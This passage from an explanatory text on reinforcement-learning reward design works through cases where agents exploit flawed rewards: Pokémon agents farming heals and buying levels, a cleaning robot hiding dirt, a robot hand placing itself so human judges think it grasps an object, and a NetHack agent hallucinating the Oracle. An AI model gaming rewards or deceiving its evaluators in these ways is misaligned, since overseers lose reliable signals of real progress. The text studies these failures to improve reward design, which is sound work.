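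A designer could prevent the loss by rewarding only new maximums of the total level, as Nichol and colleagues did with Sonic's position. But the agent could still buy levels. A salesman near Mt. Moon offers a Magikarp, a weak Pokémon that adds five levels to the party, and GamesRadar reports that Whidden's agent bought it more than 10,000 times. In the later reward by Pleines and colleagues, five levels add 2.5 to the reward below the threshold and 0.625 above it, so the agent gains less from such purchases once its party is strong.

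The healing reward gave the agent a reason to visit Pokémon Centers again. Each visit also has a lasting benefit, because after the whole party faints, the player wakes up at the last Center they used, or at home in the first town if they have never used one. The baseline and the agent without the healing reward both lost their whole party nine to ten times per episode. But the agent without the reward almost never used a Center, so it had to walk back from the first town. It reached Cerulean City slightly more often than the baseline but needed about 3,500 more steps, and it rarely beat Misty.

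The same reward led to a loop when the agent started with Bulbasaur, a grass Pokémon. Bulbasaur can learn Leech Seed, a move that drains the opponent's health every turn and gives it to Bulbasaur. The wild Zubats in Mt. Moon have a similar move, Leech Life. When the two battle, they drain each other, so Bulbasaur repeatedly loses and regains health. The agent got a reward for every gain and no penalty for the losses. When Bulbasaur was close to fainting, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center and got another reward there.

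These agents healed 399 times per episode on average, compared with 23 times for humans and 13 for the baseline. They reached Mt. Moon in 94% of test episodes but never reached Cerulean City. Without the healing reward, agents that started with Bulbasaur reached the city in 26% of episodes.

Suppose Bulbasaur regains a tenth of its health every 20 steps. Each gain earns 0.25, so repeating this forever has a discounted value of 0.25/(1 − 0.997²⁰) = 4.3, more than the reward for completing two events immediately. The real battles ended, but a trip to a Pokémon Center and back restarted the cycle. Subtracting the same amount for lost health would make the loop worthless. But the agent would then lose reward in every battle before earning any, which could teach it to run away from battles again.

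In three other experiments, two with different starting conditions and one with a network that had memory, at least one of the five runs showed a simpler version of the loop. The agent fought wild Pokémon near the first town and went home to the player's mother, who heals the party for free. The published success rate against Brock for the agent with memory is 76%, with a standard deviation of 40 points. A single failed run could account for most of that shortfall, because four runs that beat Brock in nearly every episode and a fifth that never does would average just under 80%, with the same standard deviation.

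### The skipped gym leader and the wrong starter

The baseline agent usually passed through Cerulean City without beating Misty. She is a difficult opponent, and an agent can skip her and continue to collect rewards, because reaching the next city requires only Bill's quest. Beating her earns 2 points, no more than an easy optional event. Pleines and colleagues suggest that such important events may need a larger reward. The player later needs her badge to use Cut, a move that removes small trees. One of these trees blocks the third gym, which none of the agents reached.

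To use Cut, the player must obtain an item, teach the move to a suitable Pokémon, stand in front of the tree and select the move from a menu. Nothing earlier in the game requires these actions. A designer could reward each one, but each new reward could have side effects.

In another experiment, the agent chose its own first Pokémon. It consistently took Charmander, a fire Pokémon that does poorly against Brock, although Squirtle would have been the most effective choice. Squirtle takes one more button press to pick up than Charmander, and Bulbasaur takes two more.

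The discount factor makes this small delay decisive. The first Pokémon is at level 5, so taking it earns 2 for the event and 2.5 for the levels, a total of 4.5. Waiting one step reduces that by 0.3%, or about 0.0135. A reward for beating Brock, some 3,000 steps later, keeps only 0.997³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.00012 of its value. To make up for the extra press, choosing Squirtle would have to add about 111 to the reward at that point, equivalent to 55 events.

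With γ = 0.9995, the extra press would reduce the discounted return by about 0.002, and a reward 3,000 steps away would keep 22% of its value. An advantage of 0.01 at Brock's gym would then be enough to outweigh the extra press. Pleines and colleagues instead propose training the agent on longer actions, such as "choose a starter", so that one button press no longer makes a difference.

Some failures had causes other than the reward or the discount factor. Bill's quest requires three interactions in a fixed order, and leaving his house before finishing resets it. In an experiment with faster text and no battle animations, 71% of the agents visited the house but only 19% completed the quest. With the same rewards, the agent with memory reached Cerulean City in 49% of episodes and finished the quest in 48%. Remembering what it had just done probably helped, although this agent also had its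 worst runs elsewhere in the game.

### Penalties for loops and menu spam

*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) focuses on the first minutes of the game. It trains PPO agents on three separate tasks: leaving the player's house, reaching tall grass outside the first town, and winning the first battle against the player's rival. All three come before the point where Pleines and colleagues usually started their agent.

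Mudireddy and Patibandla's first agents paced between two squares, kept pressing A or did nothing. Some turned on the spot because the game needs one press to turn and another to step. The pair fixed this by making each movement action send both presses. They also removed the Start and Select buttons, which open menus.

The new reward covered movement, exploration and larger achievements. The agent received 20 for reaching tall grass and 50 for winning the battle. It also received 0.2 per unit of distance moved, even over ground it had already visited. With γ = 0.999, pacing forever at one unit per step would give a discounted return of 0.2/(1 − 0.999) = 200 from this term alone, ten times the reward for reaching the grass.

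To stop this, they added several penalties:

- A small penalty applied when the agent had visited a square more than three times in an episode, and a larger one after five visits.
- A detector looked for repeated patterns in the last 20 actions and subtracted reward when it found one. Breaking out of the pattern earned a small bonus.
- Another check penalized the agent for repeatedly returning to the same small area.
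- Pressing the same button more than three times in a row cost 0.1, and going beyond five presses cost a further 0.2.

Large penalties made training collapse, so Mudireddy and Patibandla reduced them to about a tenth of their original size. The final penalties, between 0.02 and 0.2, are similar to the reward for pacing. Removing the distance reward might have been simpler, since other terms already rewarded the agent for reaching new squares.

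With the penalties against loops, the share of episodes that Mudireddy and Patibandla classified as loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. They counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one square more than ten times or triggered the pattern detector more than 20 times. The penalties targeted these behaviours, so the drop doesn't show that the agent got further in the game. Measures against button spam, including the removal of Start and Select, raised the share of movement actions from 27.2% to 68.2%, but that doesn't show further progress either.

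The final agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60% and won around half their battles. The paper doesn't give success rates without the penalties or for random play. During testing, a person sometimes had to press a button to get the agent through a dialogue. These results are modest for such short tasks, but each training run lasted only a few hundred thousand steps.

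### Reaching the end of the game

David Rubinstein, a co-author of the *Pokémon Red* paper, and his colleagues got much further in a separate project, presented in March 2025. In *Results*, they report that their PPO agent can beat the whole game, with some caveats. Its network has only about 5 million parameters but receives much more information than the agent in the paper. According to *RL Algorithm and Policy*, it receives the current location, the contents of the player's bag, and each Pokémon's species, type and moves, among other things. Its memory spans roughly 1,000 steps at best.

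The agent again starts after the parcel errand, this time with Bulbasaur or Charmander, because both can learn Cut. In *The Environment*, the developers list the parts of the game that scripts handled for it:

- The player has unlimited money, and the program throws away unimportant items when the bag is full.
- Scripts teach the moves Surf and Strength to a Pokémon, use Surf where necessary and solve the puzzles that require Strength.
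- Scripts use the flute that wakes sleeping Pokémon and the move that lights dark caves.
- Near the end of the game, the program blocks an exit so that the agent can't walk away from the final battles.

The developers also removed their earlier scripts for teaching and using Cut. They had seen winning runs with each remaining script switched off on its own, but had not yet managed a stable run with all of them off.

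The agent needed less help with battles because it can lose and try again as often as necessary, and its Pokémon gain levels along the way. *Pokémon Battling* explains that the developers therefore made sure the agent could gain levels when it needed them and didn't try to teach it good tactics.

The developers also changed how training progressed through the game, as they describe in *The Swarm*. Many copies of the agent play at once, and whenever one completes a required objective, all the others load its saved game and continue from there. If 100 copies each have a 5% chance of completing an objective, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds, and then all 100 can practise the next part. Before this change, the copies were spread over such different parts of the game that the policy stopped improving, which delayed the project for months.

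Sharing saved games makes the result hard to compare with the 4.19 milestones of Pleines and colleagues, who started every test episode from the same point. A chain of copies can reach the end even if a single copy would rarely do so alone. The developers acknowledge that agents trained this way may not generalise, and they clear the saved games after every win so that training restarts from the beginning. *Results* reports winning runs but no success rate.

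Exploration rewards also had to change, because in a game this long, an agent that earns a reward only once for each square gets nothing for crossing familiar ground on the way to a new objective. The program therefore resets its record of visited squares from time to time while the game continues, so the agent can earn the reward for each square once more after each reset.

Even so, exploration didn't lead the agent to every place it needed to go. The story requires a visit to the Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's base under an arcade. In *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and &lt;10M Parameters* (2025), an online discussion of the project, someone who appears to be one of the developers explains that too few copies stayed in the hideout. Instead, the agent wandered the world collecting other rewards or fought wild Pokémon in a tower.

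The developers solved this by adding rewards for being in important locations. They dislike this solution because it builds their own knowledge of the story into the reward. A human player learns where to go from the game's dialogue, but the agent can't read. The developers write in *Results* that they don't know how to remove the location rewards without giving the agent that ability.

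## Writing and testing a reward for useful behaviour

The *Pokémon Red* developers usually discovered a fault in their reward by training an agent for many hours and watching what it did. A designer can find many such faults earlier, with a list and some arithmetic. The following procedure draws on the cases so far:

1. Write down the task metric, in terms a program can measure, before writing any reward.
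2. List behaviours that would earn reward without improving the metric, such as waiting, looping, dying early or collecting only the easiest term.
3. Reward achievements rather than the actions that usually lead to them, and pay for each achievement once per episode.
4. Set the size of each term with the discount factor in mind, allowing for the number of steps the agent needs to earn it.
5. Write out a few sample plays, good and bad, rank them by the metric, and check that their returns come out in the same order.
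6. Train an agent for a short time.
7. Watch complete episodes.
8. Log each reward term separately, and log the task metric next to them.

The first five steps require no training, so the designer can repeat them after every change to the reward.

### Milestones in the corridor

In the corridor from the section on distance rewards, the agent starts at cell 5, the key is at 0, the locked door is at 10 and the exit is at 20. The task metric is whether the agent reaches the exit and, if so, in how few steps. The designer should worry in particular that the agent might wait at the door, or pick up the key and then do nothing.

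Suppose picking up the key earns 1, opening the door earns 1, reaching the exit earns 5, and every step costs 0.01. An agent that fetches the key first picks it up on step 5, opens the door on step 15 and leaves on step 25. With γ = 0.9, its return is

0.9⁴ + 0.9¹⁴ + 5 × 0.9²⁴ − 0.01 × (1 − 0.9²⁵)/(1 − 0.9) = 1.19

The table lists four plans, from best to worst in the designer's opinion. In the discounted columns, an agent that idles or waits does so forever, while in the last column it does so until a 200-step limit.

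| Plan | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, then exit | 1.19 | 5.54 | 6.75 |
| Door, then key, then exit | 0.35 | 4.91 | 6.65 |
| Take the key and idle | 0.56 | −0.04 | −1.00 |
| Wait at the door | −0.10 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

At γ = 0.9 the reward fails the test, because taking the key and idling earns a higher return than finishing by the longer route. Discounting causes the failure, since the reward ranks the plans correctly without it. The exit reward is five times the key reward, but it comes so late that it adds only 0.40 to the return of the best plan, while the key adds 0.66.

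PPO could still learn the task at γ = 0.9, because the plan with the highest return is the intended one. An agent that already has the key has an expected return of 0.98 if it goes on to the exit and −0.10 if it idles. But a designer who compared two half-trained agents by their returns might keep the one that never leaves the corridor.

Raising γ above about 0.92 corrects the order. Raising the exit reward to 13 or halving the key reward also corrects it, although halving the key reward leaves a margin of less than 0.01. With γ = 0.99, every plan that finishes beats every plan that doesn't by almost 5.

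The agent must receive the reward for picking up the key only once per episode. If it could drop the key and get another point for picking it up again, repeating this forever would give a return of about 47 at γ = 0.99, more than eight times that of the best plan in the table.

Milestone rewards give less frequent feedback than distance-based rewards, so their spacing matters. An agent that moves at random takes roughly 100 steps to get from the key to the door and roughly 400 from the key to the exit, so the door reward gives it something to learn from much sooner.

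### What trial and error does to a reward

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error, which means writing a reward, training an agent, adjusting the reward and training again.

To see how well this works, they gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to train an agent for a task called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

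The participants could have used the metric as the reward, with 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from this, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward anyway. 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed to solve the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. When the food and water were close together, 83% of the rewards worked, so a designer who tested only that easy arrangement would have missed many of the faults.

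One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered the best state, and −1 for being both, which they considered the worst. Being hungry but not thirsty earned 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry earned −0.35. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. The agent earns 0.3 on most steps there, while the food can be nine steps away, and the agent has only a 39% chance of walking that far without becoming thirsty.

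Booth and colleagues report that 83% of participants rated each state by how good it seemed on its own, while only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time. The ranking test in step 5 counters this habit because it compares whole plays.

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm and settings used to tune it. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. They used Q-learning to train agents on Hungry Thirsty with 5,196 rewards, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the task metric over all of training. Then they changed the discount factor and ranked the rewards again.

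They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way, −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.07 for the rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, so, ignoring ties, they agreed on only about 53.5% of pairs.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect on 107 rewards that participants wrote. Tau was 0.25 between PPO and A2C, a related algorithm, and −0.04 between PPO and DDQN, which learns a value for each action. One reward led to a total score of 232,055 with DDQN but only 107 with A2C. For PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task metric.

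In the user study, 22 participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest arrangement. Booth and colleagues classified 15 of them (68%) as having overfitted, because they had tried another reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms, by an average of at least four steps without hunger per episode. The classification did not account for the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen, so the 15 may include people who simply submitted a worse reward than another they had tried.

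All these results come from one small task, and scoring agents over all of training favours rewards that help them learn quickly. Still, a reward copied from a successful project may not work with another algorithm or γ. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward. One describes the task and stays fixed, so designers can use it to compare agents. The other helps a particular algorithm learn, and designers can adjust it freely.

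### Putting a number on the ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the ranking test into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some sample plays, and a program ranks the same plays by their returns under a given reward and discount factor. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

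σ = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

- P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order.
- Q is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders.
- X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking.
- Y is the number of pairs tied only in the person's ranking.

The four plans in the corridor form six pairs. At γ = 0.99 the reward ranks all six pairs as the designer does, so σ = 1. At γ = 0.9 it ranks five as the designer does and reverses one, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the designer thinks the two failures are equally bad, the scores drop to 0.91 and 0.55, because the reward still ranks one failure above the other.

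Under the conditions that Muslimani and colleagues give, multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding potential-based shaping does not change the score. For shaping, the plays in each pair must start from the same state or from the same distribution of starting states. A designer can therefore test a shaped reward without first removing the shaping.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, again on Hungry Thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 sample plays and chose between two rewards. With only the rewards and the ranked plays, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and to 95% when a chart of the rankings was added. They also found the task easier with the coefficient, rating the workload at 3.19 out of 7 without it, 1.96 with it and 1.83 with the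 chart as well.

The study tested the coefficient under favourable conditions. A program produced the "expert" ranking from the task metric, so it contained no human mistakes, and the participants chose between finished rewards instead of writing their own. The agents used to judge their choices learned with algorithms other than PPO.

The coefficient also treats all disagreements alike, so a reward that ranks a disaster above a success can score the same as one that swaps two nearly equal plays. It covers only the plays in the sample, so it can't reveal a problem like circling in the lagoon in *CoastRunners* if nobody thinks to include it. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied plays, for instance from agents partly trained with different rewards.

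### Sanity checks before and after training

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight sanity checks for rewards and apply them to 19 papers on self-driving cars. Most of the checks carry over to games.

One check is to look for shaping without a guarantee. The sign is a term that rewards usually helpful behaviour, such as staying in the centre of the lane, instead of a result the designer wants. At least 13 of the 19 papers used such terms. Knox and colleagues examined eight of these papers closely and found that none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Designers can fix this by writing the two as separate functions, using a shaping method with a guarantee if possible, and reporting both totals.

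Another check is to compare the returns of two plays when everyone would agree which is better. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return. The *Super Mario Bros.* reward described earlier is also higher for failing after some progress than for staying put. Before time penalties, Mario gets about 985 if he dies after covering 1,000 units and nothing if he stands still. That may be acceptable in a game, where a failed attempt does little harm, but the designer should know about it.

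Designers can use the same method to check how much risk a reward encourages. Suppose an agent can finish a level safely for a return of 100. It can also look for more coins first, which brings the return to 130 if it survives and 0 if it dies. The expected returns are equal when the chance of survival is 100/130 ≈ 0.77, so the reward favours looking for coins unless the risk of dying is above 23%. If the designer would accept only a 5% risk, the reward for coins is too large or the penalty for dying is too small.

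Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that none of the nine driving rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

After training, a similar comparison can help the designer decide whether the reward or the learning algorithm caused a failure. The designer takes an episode in which the agent did something undesirable, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculates both returns. If the original earns more, the reward encourages the behaviour. If the corrected version earns more, the agent hasn't yet learned what the reward favours, and the designer should look at exploration, the network or the length of training. For example, with γ = 0.99, an agent that idles after taking the key earns −0.04, while walking on to the exit would earn 5.54, so the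 reward doesn't favour idling.

The other four checks are for warning signs, which don't prove that the reward is faulty. These signs are outcomes the reward leaves out, outcomes it counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the task. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, and when watching the agent changes the designer's understanding of what the task requires.

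*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. The same is true of a large game, so the designer has to train agents and watch them. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends watching agents because learning curves don't show whether an agent is exploiting a bug.

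PyTorch also recommends tracking each term of the reward, since an agent may concentrate on whichever is easiest to earn. In the corridor, ignoring step costs, an average total reward of 1 could mean that every agent takes the key and stops, or that one in seven finishes and the rest get nothing. Logging the rewards for the key, the door and the exit separately shows which is happening.

If one term dominates, the designer can change its weight or multiply the terms instead of adding them. For example, a walking robot whose reward is speed times balance can't make up for falling over by moving faster. But a product can make early learning harder, because the agent gets nothing until both factors are above zero.

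### The reward behind OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a PPO system that defeated the world champions at *Dota 2* in April 2019. In the game, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 steps for the agent.

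The task metric was winning. The reward had more than 20 terms, which team members chose at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game. They later made only minor changes. The table shows some of the terms.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
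| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero |
| Gaining or losing health | Up to 2 for full health | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |

Killing an enemy hero brings a lot of gold and experience, which have their own rewards. The kill itself therefore has a reward of −0.6, which reduces the total so that the agent doesn't value kills too highly. A penalty like this is one way to correct for an outcome that several reward terms count.

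The health reward follows a curve, with a hero at a fraction x of its full health scoring (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2. With the weight of 2, rising from zero to a tenth of full health adds 0.44 to the reward, while regaining the last tenth adds only 0.10, so the agent gains most from health when it is close to dying. Losing health subtracts as much reward as regaining it adds, which rules out the healing loop from *Pokémon Red*.

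The program then adjusted these rewards in three ways. First, it subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so the rewards of all ten heroes added up to zero. If both teams collect the same amount of gold without fighting, neither gains any reward on average. A team is also penalized for losing a tower, so the agent learns to defend its towers without a separate reward for doing so.

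Second, the program multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes grow stronger during a match and collect far more reward late than early, so without this correction training would concentrate on the final phase. After 40 minutes the factor is 0.6⁴ = 0.13. The table gives a barracks a larger reward than winning, but by then the barracks is worth 0.78 and winning is still worth 5.

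Third, the program shared rewards within each team. If a hero earned ρ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Berner and colleagues call τ "team spirit". Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. At τ = 0.2, the first hero receives 0.84 and each of the others 0.04. At τ = 0.97, the first receives 0.22 and the others 0.19.

The designers wanted the heroes to play for the team, which corresponds to τ = 1. But when an untrained hero's reward depends mostly on its four teammates, the reward barely shows which of the hero's own actions helped. The designers therefore started with a low τ, so that each hero could learn basic skills, and raised it later. In an earlier version of the system, τ rose from 0.2 to 0.97 during training.

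Berner and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to test how necessary the detailed reward was. They trained an agent only on winning and losing, and extended its effective horizon from three minutes to an hour so that the result of the match could influence early decisions. To their surprise, the agent reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 105 for a hand-written program that could beat beginners and 254 for the final OpenAI Five. However, it learned much more slowly and played the early part of the match less well.

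Self-play helped here, as it does in Go. The experiment was too small to show whether rewarding results alone could have produced a champion. The full-scale system trained for ten months, and each experiment was so expensive that Berner and colleagues settled many design questions without full tests. Nobody therefore knows whether a much shorter list of rewards would have done as well.

### Limits instead of penalties

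An agent will still choose a penalised behaviour if the reward from it is larger than the penalty. If a racing agent gains 5 by cutting a corner and the penalty is 3, it will cut the corner. A larger penalty prevents this, but the designer has to know the most the agent could gain, and that may increase as the agent gets better at the game.

A constraint limits how often the behaviour may occur, whatever the agent could gain from it. The simplest kind removes the action altogether, as Mudireddy and Patibandla did with the Start and Select buttons in *Pokémon Red*. Alternatively, the designer sets a limit, such as an average of one collision per race, and the program tries to find a penalty that enforces it. The program raises the penalty while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it while the agent stays within it.

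*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives an example in which the effect of a limit can be calculated exactly. A robot has to clean four patches of dirt from a 5 × 5 grid. It can vacuum up a patch and carry it to a bin, or hide it under a rug. A cheap sensor reports how many squares look clean, so the proxy reward increases either way. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin.

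An agent trained on the sensor hid two patches and delivered none. Osei then defined a cost of 1 for every patch the robot hides and for any patch it is still carrying when the episode ends. The robot can carry only one patch at a time, so every patch that disappears from the sensor has been delivered, hidden or left in the robot. Over an episode, therefore,

proxy reward = true reward + cost

where the proxy reward is the increase in the number of squares that look clean. If the program never allows the cost to exceed K, the true reward must be at least the proxy reward minus K. With K = 0, every patch that looks clean really is. This doesn't make the robot work hard, since doing nothing also costs nothing, but it makes the sensor trustworthy.

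Osei proved this guarantee but did not train an agent with a hard limit; the experiment used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost. The new agent hid nothing and delivered two of the four patches. However, it also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not fully explain the result.

Osei describes the final policy as free of both tricks, but this seems inconsistent with the reported figures. The agent had a cost of 1 without hiding anything, so it must have ended the episode carrying a patch. Discounting may have contributed. The robot gets a reward of 1 as soon as it picks up a patch, but the penalty of 2 comes only at the end of the episode. With γ = 0.95, that penalty is worth less than 1 if it comes 14 steps later, so the agent can gain by picking up a patch it will never deliver. To enforce a hard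 limit, the program could stop the robot from picking up dirt when too little time remains to deliver it.

A limit is therefore the better choice when a behaviour is never acceptable, or when the designer knows how much of it is acceptable but not how large the penalty should be. A penalty suits trade-offs, such as losing some health to win a fight. Both methods require the program to detect the behaviour, so neither stops a trick the designer hasn't thought of. The equation for the cleaning robot holds only because Osei could list everything that can happen to a patch of dirt.

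### Characters that must move believably

The advice to reward results rather than behaviour has an exception in games, because players see how a computer-controlled character behaves. A guard who reaches the player by scraping along a wall has completed the task but looks wrong. In such cases, the task metric should include how the character moves.

Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes an agent that had to reach a goal behind two walls as quickly as possible. It took the shortest path and dragged itself along the walls. A penalty for being close to a wall was the obvious fix, but if the penalty was too large, the agent kept an unnatural distance from the walls. If the balance between style and speed was badly chosen, the agent ignored the goal and went to the point farthest from any wall. Adjusting the balance by hand was slow because each attempt required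 another training run, which could take hours.

The researchers first tried to keep the style reward from interfering with the task by using potential-based shaping, subtracting the previous step's style reward from the current one. They report that the agent kept its task performance and moved in the desired style. This is puzzling, because exact potential-based shaping can't make a slower but more natural path the best one. Their description leaves out the discount factor, and without it shaping can change which path is best. Training may also have ended before the shaping's effect disappeared.

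They then turned the balance into a limit that a game designer can understand. If the agent loses one point per second, a task reward of −15 means it took 15 seconds to reach the goal. The designer sets the minimum acceptable task reward, and the program increases the weight of the style reward as long as the agent stays above that minimum. When the agent becomes too slow, the program reduces the weight.

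In their experiment, the agent started with a task reward of 150. When the designer's minimum was also 150, the agent's path hardly changed because it had no time to spare. As the designer lowered the minimum towards 110, the agent kept farther away from the walls, and its task reward settled near each new minimum.

The researchers still needed a style reward, and found that "staying away from the walls" didn't fully describe the movement they wanted. They therefore trained a network to recognise that movement, using about 50 choices, each between two short clips.

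## Rewards from people and language models

A designer can fit a reward function to people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better, instead of writing a formula. The network that learned natural movement from about 50 choices between clips is a small example. This method suits tasks in which people recognise good play but can't define it in code. Some designers have since used language models to make the judgements, and others have a language model write the reward function.

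### Fitting a reward to human choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without giving them the true reward. In the games, they even blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent played, and a learning algorithm adjusted its policy to collect more predicted reward.
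2. The program selected pairs of clips from the agent's play, each one to two seconds long. A person picked the better clip, declared a tie or skipped the pair.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, trained on the answers so far and supplied the predicted reward.

The reward model gives a number to every step. If R_A and R_B are the totals for clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

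P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

With totals of 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted probability that the person picks A is 0.73. Training minimises −ln of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. This is 0.31 if they pick A and 1.31 if they pick B, so a surprising answer changes the model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which stops a single mistaken answer from pushing the model to extreme values.

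The formula depends only on the difference between the totals. An Atari clip lasted 25 steps, so adding 1 to the reward for every step would add 25 to both totals and leave the probability unchanged. Comparisons between equally long clips therefore can't show whether the agent should get a bonus or a penalty for each step it stays alive, although that choice can determine whether it finishes a level or stalls. Christiano and colleagues set the average predicted reward to zero and hid the ends of episodes from the agent, so the agent in effect played one endless game. Adding a constant to the reward at every step of such a game changes every policy's return by the same amount. In a game with real endings, the designer would have to choose the constant.

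For each Atari game, people compared about 5,500 pairs of clips, which took roughly five hours. The clips covered at most 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the 50 million training steps. The policies learned with A2C, an algorithm related to PPO, which came out the same year as this work.

The results varied between the seven games. In *Pong* and *BeamRider*, answers generated automatically from the true score trained agents about as well as the score itself. Human answers usually did as well as automatic ones or slightly worse, but the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, human answers worked better than the score did with a similar algorithm. Random play rarely overtakes a car, but people also preferred clips in which the agent got closer to overtaking one. Each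 result with human answers comes from a single training run.

The method also produced behaviour that nobody had a reward function for. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour to make.

People had to keep making comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, some *Pong* agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys. The reward model had learned only from early, clumsy play, so it predicted poorly once the agent reached new situations.

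### The hand in front of the camera

In another task from the same project, a robot hand had to grasp an object while people judged it through a single camera. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it.

The reward model had learned what people preferred, but people preferred clips of a failure because they couldn't tell it was one. More comparisons from the same camera would probably have reinforced the mistake. The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

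### A language model as the judge

Human answers are slow to collect, and a long game produces far more situations than people can compare. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) used the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 to make these comparisons for *NetHack*. In that game, agents can earn points by killing monsters near the surface without trying to win.

Llama 2 compared pairs of the short text messages that *NetHack* displays on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." It didn't see the map or choose any actions. The messages came from games played by agents at different stages of training with the score as the reward. For each pair, the model was prompted to summarise its knowledge of *NetHack*, analyse both messages, and then choose one or neither.

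Klissarov and colleagues fitted a reward network to these choices with the same formula as above, using single messages instead of clips. They then converted its output r̂ into the reward

r = r̂/Nᵝ if r̂ ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

where N counts how often the message has appeared in the episode. The threshold ε removes weak preferences, which may be noise. Dividing by Nᵝ makes repetition less profitable, as in the exploration bonuses that count visits.

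An agent trained with a PPO-based algorithm on this reward alone got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Adding the two rewards worked even better. The score-trained agent hurried down the dungeon, where each new level brings points, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained only on Llama 2's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer.

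Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the reward also helped because it came early. Opening a door has no value in itself, but it usually leads to something new. A reward for opening one arrives before the discovery, which shortens the delay between the action and its reward.

### Hallucinating the goal

The hardest test was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The environment gave a reward of 50 when the Oracle was next to the agent. Agents that combined this reward with Llama 2's succeeded about 30% of the time according to Klissarov and colleagues, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. Earlier methods had made no real progress without human demonstrations.

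But the successful agents almost never left the first level. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, killed it and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations that make *NetHack* display monsters as other creatures. They then had to stay near a monster without attacking it and survive until the game happened to display it as the Oracle. The environment checked only what the monster looked like, so it counted this as success.

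The faulty check was in the hand-written task reward, not the reward from Llama 2. An agent trained only on the task reward didn't find the trick, presumably because it rarely survived long enough or had no reason to seek out the mold. Training with Llama 2's reward taught the agent to fight and survive, which allowed it to exploit the fault in the task reward. A designer who tests two rewards separately can therefore miss a problem that appears only when an agent receives both.

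The method still performed well on a version of the task that counted success only when the agent wasn't hallucinating, though its success rate was lower.

### Reward functions written by a language model

A reward model is a neural network, so a designer can't easily read it or correct one term. Another approach is to have a language model write ordinary reward code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built a system that repeats the following loop:

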